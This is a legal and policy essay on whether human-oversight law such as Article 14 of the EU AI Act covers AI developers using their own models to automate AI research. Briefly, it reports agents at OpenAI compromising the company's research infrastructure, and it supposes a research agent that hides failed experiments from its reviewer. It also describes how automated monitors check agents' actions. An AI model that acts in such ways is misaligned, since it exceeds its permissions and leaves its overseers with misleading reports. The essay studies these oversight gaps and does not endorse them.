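# Whether human oversight law reaches AI developers' internal research automation

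## AI that builds AI, and the laws that might govern it

Companies that develop large AI models now use those models to do part of the development work. The models write the software that trains later models, run experiments and interpret the results. Internal research automation is an AI developer's use of its own AI to build or improve AI. Other writers use near-synonyms, such as "autonomous AI research and development" in Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026). "Recursive self-improvement" is a narrower term. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and states in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point. Internal research automation also covers everything short of that, and much of it is already routine.

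Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on human oversight of AI with settings in mind such as a bank scoring loan applicants or an employer filtering job candidates, where the organisation using the AI and the people it affects are easy to tell apart. When a laboratory uses AI to build AI, the user is also the maker, and the people affected are those who later encounter the next model.

### What the agents do

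An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. It can work for minutes or many hours, opening files, running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes things a company may let an agent do internally but would never let a customer's chatbot do: read the company's private code, write experimental code, connect to other internal AI systems, and launch training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Internal models are often less restricted, too. For research, developers commonly use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because they haven't had the training that makes public models refuse harmful ones.

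The work goes in a cycle. A researcher gives the agent a goal, perhaps only a sentence. The agent proposes an experiment, writes the code for it, starts a small training run, reads the measurements and reports back. If the result looks good, the agent prepares a change to the company's shared code. Once someone approves the change and merges it into the shared code, the next large training run will include it.

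AI agents contribute more to some stages of AI research than to others. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this scheme to sort the output of the company's own agents. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

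Anthropic has published one case in which agents did nearly the whole research cycle. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic concedes that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents are also best suited to problems with one clear number to improve, so the case provides little evidence about research where nobody knows what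 a good answer looks like.

### How much of the work they do

Nearly all the published figures come from the companies themselves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It therefore matters who produced each figure below and what they counted.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative because it counts only the merged lines that can be attributed to Claude, attribution has gaps, and the remaining lines include machine-generated files that no person typed. Its executives' more familiar public claim of 90% or more also counts scripts and experimental code. The share of lines Claude wrote is a weak guide to how much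 of the thinking it did. Anthropic also reports that merged code per engineer is eight times its 2024 level, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a second measure, which comes closer to the question of who is in charge. It is an index of how much of the company's research AI performs, using Epoch AI's scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI* in the Indian newspaper Business Standard.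 More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company also acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

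The AL4 label depends on whether a human supervises, not on how much the supervisor understands. It would apply whether an engineer reads every line or glances at a summary.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans'. An hour of agent running time may not produce the same output as an hour of human work. But over a recent six-month period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and calls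 its measurements preliminary. It also says that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

The newest evidence comes from outside Anthropic, though the company kept some control over it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with access to internal data and staff. It looked at how fast Anthropic's models improve rather than the share of work that AI performs. On Anthropic's own composite of benchmark scores, models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was "about double", with a range of 1.3 to 3 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).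 METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with much uncertainty.

Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. In informal Slack polls, they guessed that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased and built by Anthropic over the previous six months, which matters for the law.

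Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. METR still disagreed publicly with Anthropic on at least one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

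### Coverage and understanding

Three bodies of law are the main candidates to govern AI that builds AI. The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and sets separate duties for developers of broadly capable, "general-purpose" models. US state laws on frontier AI, led by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, regulate companies that offer AI-generated text, images and other content to the public in mainland China.

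For each of these laws, the first question is whether it covers internal research automation. Kwon and Casper, who compared EU and US rules as of January 2026, trace the difficulty to an assumption from product regulation that development comes before deployment and legal duties begin when the product reaches the market. A model that its developer uses only in-house, which is called internal deployment, may never reach the market. Pistillo, writing in May 2026, still treats whether and how far the AI Act applies as an open question.

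Some harms can occur before a company sells its next model, so the legal checks that apply at sale do not fully close the gap. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models. Kwon and Casper add that today's decisions about internal use determine which products exist later, and that no outsider can examine those decisions. However, OpenAI found the problem and paused some of its training under its own policy, which a defender of the present arrangement can fairly cite as evidence that companies respond without a statute.

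OpenAI's account of the weeks after the shutdown also shows a problem for any law that applies to particular models. On 7 August the company restricted its newest model, Astra, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing it gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, but computing for other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. This covers only one week at one company, but it suggests that a duty that applies to a single model may move automated research to other models without reducing it.

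A law that covers a laboratory's internal use of AI may not require any human to understand what the AI did. It might require only a published policy. Another law might require real understanding, as Article 14 of the AI Act does for the people who oversee high-risk systems, but apply to a bank's loan software and not to the laboratory's internal use. Even a rule that required a person to sign off on each change would not ensure that the person understood it.

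Anthropic's monitoring figures give an idea of the scale on which any duty to understand would have to work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks all their actions before they take effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. A second automated system reads records of the agents' work afterwards and flags some 100,000 a week, one or two in every thousand. About 50 of those a week go to a human, which implies that people see roughly one record in every one or two million through escalation. Engineers also look at their own agents' output as they work, so the share that some human sees is far higher, but Anthropic's figures do not show how much higher or how closely anyone looks.

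That ordinary review shows signs of strain. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public website. That is useful, but it also means that Claude now checks code that Claude wrote. An unnamed employee quoted by Anthropic said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." One remark proves little about a workforce, but systematic evidence is scarce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reveal whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep up as that research accelerates.

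### The example laboratory

An invented developer, called the example laboratory, will serve as the test case for each law. It has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin, and it has enough computing power and revenue to count among the largest developers under the US state laws. Its most capable model, which is unreleased, can read and edit the company's code and start jobs on its computers. Each week the model proposes 400 changes to the way the company trains its next model, and six engineers approve or reject them. The company will sell the next model but will never sell this one.

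The details are there for legal reasons. The three offices give California, New York and the European Union each a possible claim to regulate the company, and testing China's rules means imagining the same set-up in Beijing. The model is never for sale, so the usual trigger for product law is missing until the company sells the successor, and then it applies only to the successor. The six engineers are the only people who could satisfy a duty to understand. Each has about 67 changes a week, or 36 minutes per change in a 40-hour week spent on nothing else.

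Suppose one of the 400 proposals is to drop one class of documents from the training data, because small test runs without them scored higher on programming tasks. The proposal comes with 200 lines of code, charts of the test runs, a summary that the model wrote, and a pass from an automated reviewer. The engineer reads the summary, checks that the charts match it, and approves. She can state correctly what changed, but she may not know why the scores rose, what the successor will lose without those documents, or whether the model ran other tests and left them out of the summary. The change then goes into the training run for the model the company will sell.

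## The legal duty to understand an AI system, and whom it binds

The engineer who approved the change to the training data could describe it but couldn't explain why it worked. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, headed "Human oversight", addresses this kind of gap in understanding, but only for high-risk systems, and the example laboratory's research agent is probably not one.

### What Article 14 asks for

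The duty in Article 14 falls on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4 lists five things the design must enable those people to do. For a hiring tool that ranks job applicants, they would work roughly like this:

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A recruiter might need to know that the tool ranks people with career breaks unreliably.
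- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. The provision asks for awareness, and a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools exist. A score of 82 could be a percentile or a probability, and the recruiter has to know which.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
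- (e) Intervene or halt the system, through a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

A person can override or stop a system without understanding it. The engineer at the example laboratory can already reject any of the 400 weekly changes. If Article 14 covered the research agent, parts (a) and (c) would be more demanding, because she would need a way to learn whether the agent leaves failed test runs out of its summaries and to work out what a higher score on a small run implies for a large one.

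Even for the systems it covers, Article 14 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". No clause obliges a particular overseer to understand a particular output. A regulator would look at the interface, the documentation and the controls, and a recruiter who understood nothing would not by herself put the provider in breach. The Act requires a check on individual outputs only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The drafters therefore knew how to require such a check and did not extend it to other systems.

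Under Article 26, a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Authority matters because a junior employee who isn't allowed to contradict the software can't override it, even if the design allows an override. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. The example laboratory would be both provider and deployer, because it built the agent and uses it.

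No company has to comply with either article yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

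Systems already in service before those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm guide sponsored by Microsoft, recommends that businesses use this exemption to gain time. The exemption would probably not help a laboratory for long, because one that keeps replacing the model inside its agent would have trouble arguing that the design had stayed the same.

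### Testing the research agent against the list

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party safety assessment, or because its use is listed in Annex III. A program that writes training code does not meet the first condition.

Annex III lists only specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; access to essential services such as credit and public benefits; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Outside critical infrastructure, most of these uses involve identifying people, assessing them or helping to make decisions about them. The example laboratory's agent doesn't score students or borrowers or run critical infrastructure, so it matches nothing on the list.

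The European Commission could not easily add AI development to the Act's list of high-risk uses. It can add uses without new legislation only within the eight existing areas, and building AI is not one of them. Adding a ninth area would require a new vote by the Parliament and the Council.

The amount of human involvement does not change this result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat a system's intended purpose as decisive, so a company can't take a hiring tool off the list by having a human sign off on its rankings. By the same reasoning, the example laboratory could dismiss all six engineers and let the agent merge its own changes without the system becoming high-risk. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice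 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

One paragraph of the draft might unintentionally cover a laboratory. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) places more weight on the user, who decides what a multi-purpose assistant is for and may take on the provider's obligations by using it for something on the high-risk list. The example laboratory is both provider and user, so it would carry the obligations on either view. Suppose it gave the unreleased model to all its staff, including recruiters, as an assistant for any task. Read literally, the draft would make the whole system high-risk, including the part that writes training code. The laboratory could avoid this with a policy restricting the model to engineering, as long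 as its own guides and examples did not encourage other uses.

All of this assumes that the Act applies to the laboratory's in-house agent, but the Act's exclusions for research and development put that in doubt.

### When the agent also manages staff

Employment is the Annex III area that a laboratory could most easily enter unintentionally. It covers AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. If the agent also decides which of the six engineers reviews each change, it could be covered if it bases those decisions on the engineers' behaviour or traits.

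Whether the agent is on the list depends on how it decides who gets each change. The European Commission places it outside the list if it sends each change to whoever is on shift, or to an engineer who holds a required qualification. It is on the list if it sends the difficult changes to the engineers who respond fastest or have the best ratings. One of the draft's examples is software that distributes a law firm's cases after scoring associates on billing hours, turnaround times and how quickly they answer email. The Commission is concerned that people who get the dull work miss out on promotion, which would apply to engineers as much as to lawyers.

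Monitoring counts as well, even if it has no effect on pay. If the laboratory worried about careless approvals and had the agent tell a manager which engineers approve changes within seconds, that tool would probably be high-risk, even though it is meant to make human review more careful. It would probably not be high-risk if the agent warned only the engineer herself. The laboratory could try to rely on an exception for systems that exist purely to protect company assets, but it would lose that exception once a manager used the data to assess someone's performance.

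Article 6(3) also exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. A tool that only compiled each engineer's recorded reviews into a monthly table might qualify, because the draft exempts a comparable system for attendance records, but a tool that recommended which engineers to trust with hard changes would not. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the Commission considers a specific recommendation or evaluation to play a decisive role, which goes beyond preparation.

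If the agent became high-risk in this way, Article 14 would apply to protect the staff, since its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A supervisor would need to be able to understand why one engineer kept getting the routine reviews. Article 14's aim would give her no reason to ask what the next model loses when the agent drops a class of documents.

The laboratory could also run the scheduling as a separate system. The Commission says it will assess linked agents as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, to stop companies from splitting up a system to avoid the rules. But it leaves out components that are genuinely separable and contribute nothing to that purpose. Writing training code contributes nothing to ranking engineers, so the research agent would most likely fall outside the high-risk system.

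### When the agent controls power or cooling

Training a large model uses a lot of electricity and produces a lot of heat, and a laboratory might let its agent manage some of the power and cooling equipment. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission reads "safety component" narrowly. It includes a system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but not systems that predict network load or handle support tickets. By the same logic, an agent that shuts down overheating machines to prevent a fire performs a safety function, but an agent that moves training jobs to cut the electricity bill does not.

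The difficult case between these is an agent that adjusts the cooling to save money, where a mistake could start a fire. The draft guidelines count a system as a safety component only if it performs one of a fixed set of protective functions, and saving money is not one of them. But the Omnibus, which lawmakers adopted two months after the draft came out, provides that an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its only job is to improve performance. Because the regulation, unlike the guidelines, is binding, the cooling agent should count as a safety component. The Commission will have to address this mismatch in the final guidelines.

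The Commission would apply the rule only where the operator is an organisation that an EU member state has formally identified as critical under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. That directive covers data-centre services, but a laboratory that runs servers only for its own research may not count as providing such a service, and one that rents computing from a cloud company leaves the cooling to that company. The draft also excludes tools that serve only cybersecurity, which would probably rule out automated monitors like the one Anthropic uses to block suspicious actions by its agents.

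### What remains of the AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the *EU AI Act*, as it stood until July 2026, required providers and deployers of any AI system, whether or not it was on the high-risk list, to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The duty took effect on 2 February 2025 and covered the six engineers unless the research exclusions applied.

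The duty was modest because it concerned general knowledge and not any particular output. But employers had to take account of the context in which staff used the AI, so a regulator could have argued that "sufficient" meant more for someone who approves changes to a frontier model than for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters.

That argument is much weaker now. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, companies must "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. This replaces a duty that aimed, however softly, at a result with a duty to make an effort. A laboratory that offered a sensible course and never checked whether anyone had learned from it could plausibly comply. The lawmakers explained that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies most, but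 they relaxed it for all companies, including developers with billions in revenue.

For the example laboratory, the duty has become weaker but the penalty for ignoring it has become clearer. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office can fine such a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. Article 4 was missing from the original list of breaches that carried the Act's standard fine, which is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

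The AI Office also gained powers that come closer to testing understanding than anything in Article 4. It can order a company to explain its AI systems, and when inspecting premises in the EU it can question staff and record their answers. An inspector at the laboratory's Dublin office could ask an engineer why the laboratory dropped a class of documents from its training data. The engineer would have to answer correctly, but "I don't know" might be a correct answer. These powers help the Office investigate breaches of other duties and don't create a duty to know the answers.

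### Colorado's version

Colorado passed the best-known American counterpart, SB 24-205, in 2024. In 2025 legislators delayed its effective date to 30 June 2026, and debate over rewriting it continued. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how a US legislature approached the problem than to what companies in Colorado must do today.

That text also used the term "high-risk", but defined it by the type of decision instead of by a list of systems. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, meaning one that significantly affected access to, or the terms of, things such as a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A decision about which documents go into a training set affects none of those things directly, so the law would not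 have covered the research agent either. It would have covered an agent that picked engineers for dismissal if any of them lived in Colorado.

Under Article 14, people watch the system while it works. Colorado's 2024 text instead let someone appeal an unfavourable decision, and the company had to offer human review if that was technically feasible. Developers also had to tell deployers how a person should monitor the system, but the text set no standard for what the human reviewer had to know about the AI.

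## Why rules about overseeing single decisions fit AI-written code and experiments poorly

Suppose the AI Act did cover the example laboratory's research agent. Article 14 would then require the company to design the agent so that its six engineers could understand, override and stop it. There is a good argument that this would achieve little, because the article suits a kind of decision that AI research rarely produces. The argument starts from three assumptions about the person doing the overseeing:

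1. She deals with separate outputs, each about one person, such as a score for one job applicant.
2. Each output reaches her before it takes effect, so there is a moment when she can accept or reject it.
3. She can tell a good output from a bad one with the information and time she has.

According to the argument, these assumptions do not hold for AI-written code and experiments, so giving people the power to reject each output would lead to many approvals but little protection.

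Article 14 doesn't state the three assumptions. Readers have to infer them from the requirements that people be able to interpret an output and disregard it in a particular case. Other parts of the article don't depend on them. An engineer can monitor or stop a system without judging any single output, and a system that controls fire alarms doesn't score applicants. The argument therefore applies to only part of Article 14, and its strength there depends on how badly each assumption fails in a laboratory.

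### Changes that matter together

A recruiter can usually disregard one applicant's score without affecting how the software scored anyone else. Changes to training code are harder to separate. Suppose the documents that the laboratory's agent wants to drop are forum threads about medical symptoms, and on the same day another engineer approves a filter that removes repetitive health articles. In small test runs, neither change hurts performance on its own. Together they might leave the next model with very little medical text, and neither engineer had any reason to check for that. Four hundred changes make 79,800 pairs, and although most pairs don't interact, someone has to know which ones do.

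The moment of approval does exist, and software teams have one advantage over recruiters because their tools record every change and let them undo it later. But once a large training run begins, the change affects the new model's billions of parameters, and removing it means training again. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that nobody may ever detect a flaw introduced this way. An engineer approves the change based on small runs, and its effects may appear months later in a different model.

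Experiments raise a further problem, because every result the engineer sees can be accurate while the conclusion is wrong. Suppose the agent tries 20 ways of altering the training data, none of which has any real effect. It counts a result as a success if chance alone would produce it one time in 20. The probability of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the agent reports only that one, the engineer sees code that runs and a chart that matches the summary, and would need to know about the other 19 runs to see the mistake.

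Peer review has a similar problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, including reviews written by AI. One expert remarked that an AI reviewer had opened a paper's code and found a problem that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. The expert thought a human reviewer would not have opened the code. These individual comments don't show how often this happens, but they do show why the result on the page may be the wrong thing to check, and that AI can help with the checking.

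### The time for each change

The six engineers have 240 working hours a week between them, which gives them 36 minutes for each change, or 18 if they spend half their time on other work. Thirty-six minutes may be enough to read 200 lines of code, but it isn't enough to repeat the test runs, find out what else the agent tried and work out what the next model might lose.

If the agent proposes 800 changes a week, the review time for each falls to 18 minutes, or nine if the engineers spend only half the week reviewing. Hiring six more engineers would bring the 18 minutes back up to 36. The engineers would still have less time per pair to check how changes affect each other, because 800 changes make 319,600 possible pairs, about four times as many as before.

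One mid-sized software company has already been through a larger increase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change submitted for approval before it joins the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. By the end of the study period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

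The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed pull requests. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. If the example laboratory followed the same path, nine engineers would have 1,240 changes to review each week and about 17 minutes for each.

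He and colleagues did not find that quality collapsed. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. When people did review AI-written changes, they wrote about 9% more comments on them than on other changes, so they were not simply approving them without scrutiny. These results are evidence against the view that people must read every change. But the authors warn that these measures miss many defects and do not capture how easy the code will be to maintain. Developers might never reverse a change that introduced a flaw into training data, because the software would still work. The study also covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, and its review figures describe trends over time without isolating AI as the cause.

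Studies of open-source projects give mixed evidence on how much review AI-written code gets. Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per thousand lines had fallen by roughly half across 224 organisations since early 2024. The fall was almost as large for code with no detectable sign of AI use, so AI authorship alone can't explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones. Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure review, since a longer change can get more comments in total but fewer per line.

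There is less evidence from inside AI laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He may not be typical, but his account suggests that a researcher can approve code after reading little of it.

### Whether the overseer can judge

More time would help the engineers only if they could recognise a mistake. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, such as a reversed condition, and asked the participants to find them. They found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot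 and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

The laboratory's engineers most resemble the participants who read unseen code, because the agent proposes the changes and they only approve or reject them. Their task is harder in some respects. The participants read short programs that they knew contained errors, whereas an engineer doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The planted errors were also visible in the code, unlike a misleading choice of experiments. Still, the researchers used a small AI model and small tasks, so we can infer little about a frontier laboratory from the percentages themselves.

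People can also produce good code without understanding it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent did better on the task but much worse on questions about their own code. With the agent, novices handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less. A manager at the laboratory who saw that approved changes worked well could not conclude that the engineers understood them.

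Automation bias makes oversight harder still. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three findings from settings closer to those Article 14 covers. In one experiment, people who saw a risk score anchored on it, and their decisions were no more accurate. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions to follow a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their earlier practice. The judges' case is not over-reliance, but it suggests that giving people a tool and a role doesn't determine how they will behave over time. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably subject to others.

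These findings weaken the mismatch argument in one way, because if doctors and judges also struggle to assess an AI's output, the assumption of an able overseer is doubtful in the very fields for which lawmakers wrote Article 14. AI research makes the problem worse but did not create it. People can also do better under the right conditions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. However, *Don't blame me* (2026) warns that overseers who are accountable but lack real control can end up as scapegoats.

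### Replies to the argument

A defender of Article 14 could answer that it requires a system people can oversee effectively, not oversight of every output, and that a company could meet this requirement by controlling the process. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. So a good deal of oversight already happens before there is anything to approve. But the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

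Sampling makes this reply more precise. If a share p of the changes is faulty, a random sample of n changes contains at least one faulty change with a probability of about 1 − (1 − p)^n. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula for audits of whether staff understand their work. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. At 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

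If the engineers sampled 90 of the laboratory's changes a week, they would have two hours and 40 minutes for each. If the volume doubled to 800, they could still examine 90 and spend as long on each. But most faulty changes would get through. At a 5% fault rate, 20 of the 400 changes are faulty, and a sample of 90 would contain four or five of them. The company can use sampling to find out that its review process is failing, provided that the engineers recognise the faults, but it can't rely on sampling to stop a particular bad change.

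Automated checks can look at everything, and they are improving quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on changes known to have introduced bugs. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the change was merged, so an automated reviewer might have caught many mistakes that people missed before the merge.

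The same reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that could be understood only by looking elsewhere in the code. On a company's private code, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment in which AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on whether the code itself showed the rule it was breaking. The laboratory's code doesn't specify how much medical text the next model needs. An automated reviewer could approve the removal of the forum threads because the code does exactly what its author intended.

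Another reply is to reserve human attention for the changes that matter most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain and recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky and reversible an action is. This seems right for starting a large training run. It is harder with the 400 changes, because someone must first decide which ones are important, and a 200-line change to the training data may look routine. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds that people seem most useful at major decisions and anomalies, but says that nobody has established where the threshold should be.

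Technical tools might help find the connections. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which of an agent's planned actions depend on one awaiting approval, so that only those have to stop. That would work where one piece of code uses another's output, but it would miss the connection between the two changes to the medical text, since neither uses anything the other produces.

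The last reply is that people don't fully understand human-written code either. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants missed more than a tenth of the errors in short programs they had written themselves that day. If the law required full understanding, no software company could comply, with or without AI. But when a colleague writes the code, someone can normally explain why it was written that way. An engineer can ask an AI agent for its reasons too, but she then has to check its explanation as well.

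### Choosing the unit

The assumption that there is a moment for decision holds up best, because laboratories do have such moments. The start of a large training run is a better point for oversight than the approval of each change. The assumption that each output concerns one person is wrong here, but a law could drop it without much trouble. The assumption that the overseer can judge what she sees is badly wrong for single changes, and whether a law could still rely on it depends on what the law asks her to judge.

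Individual changes are the easiest unit to count, since software already records who approved each one, but they are also the easiest to manipulate. If the law required a certain standard of review for each change, the laboratory could combine ten changes into one and do less review without improving anyone's understanding. A person could also understand all 400 changes separately and miss their combined effect.

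An experiment is a better unit, provided it includes every run the agent made and the conclusion it drew. The engineer would then have to know about the 19 unsuccessful variants as well as the successful one. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar unit called a "contribution", which is a completed piece of work, such as an experiment with its conclusions or a new dataset, and may include hundreds of code changes. They would hold whoever directed the work and accepted the results responsible for all of it, however much AI did. They don't expect staff to explain what happens inside a model beyond what the industry as a whole understands, so an engineer could meet this standard without being able to say exactly why the scores rose.

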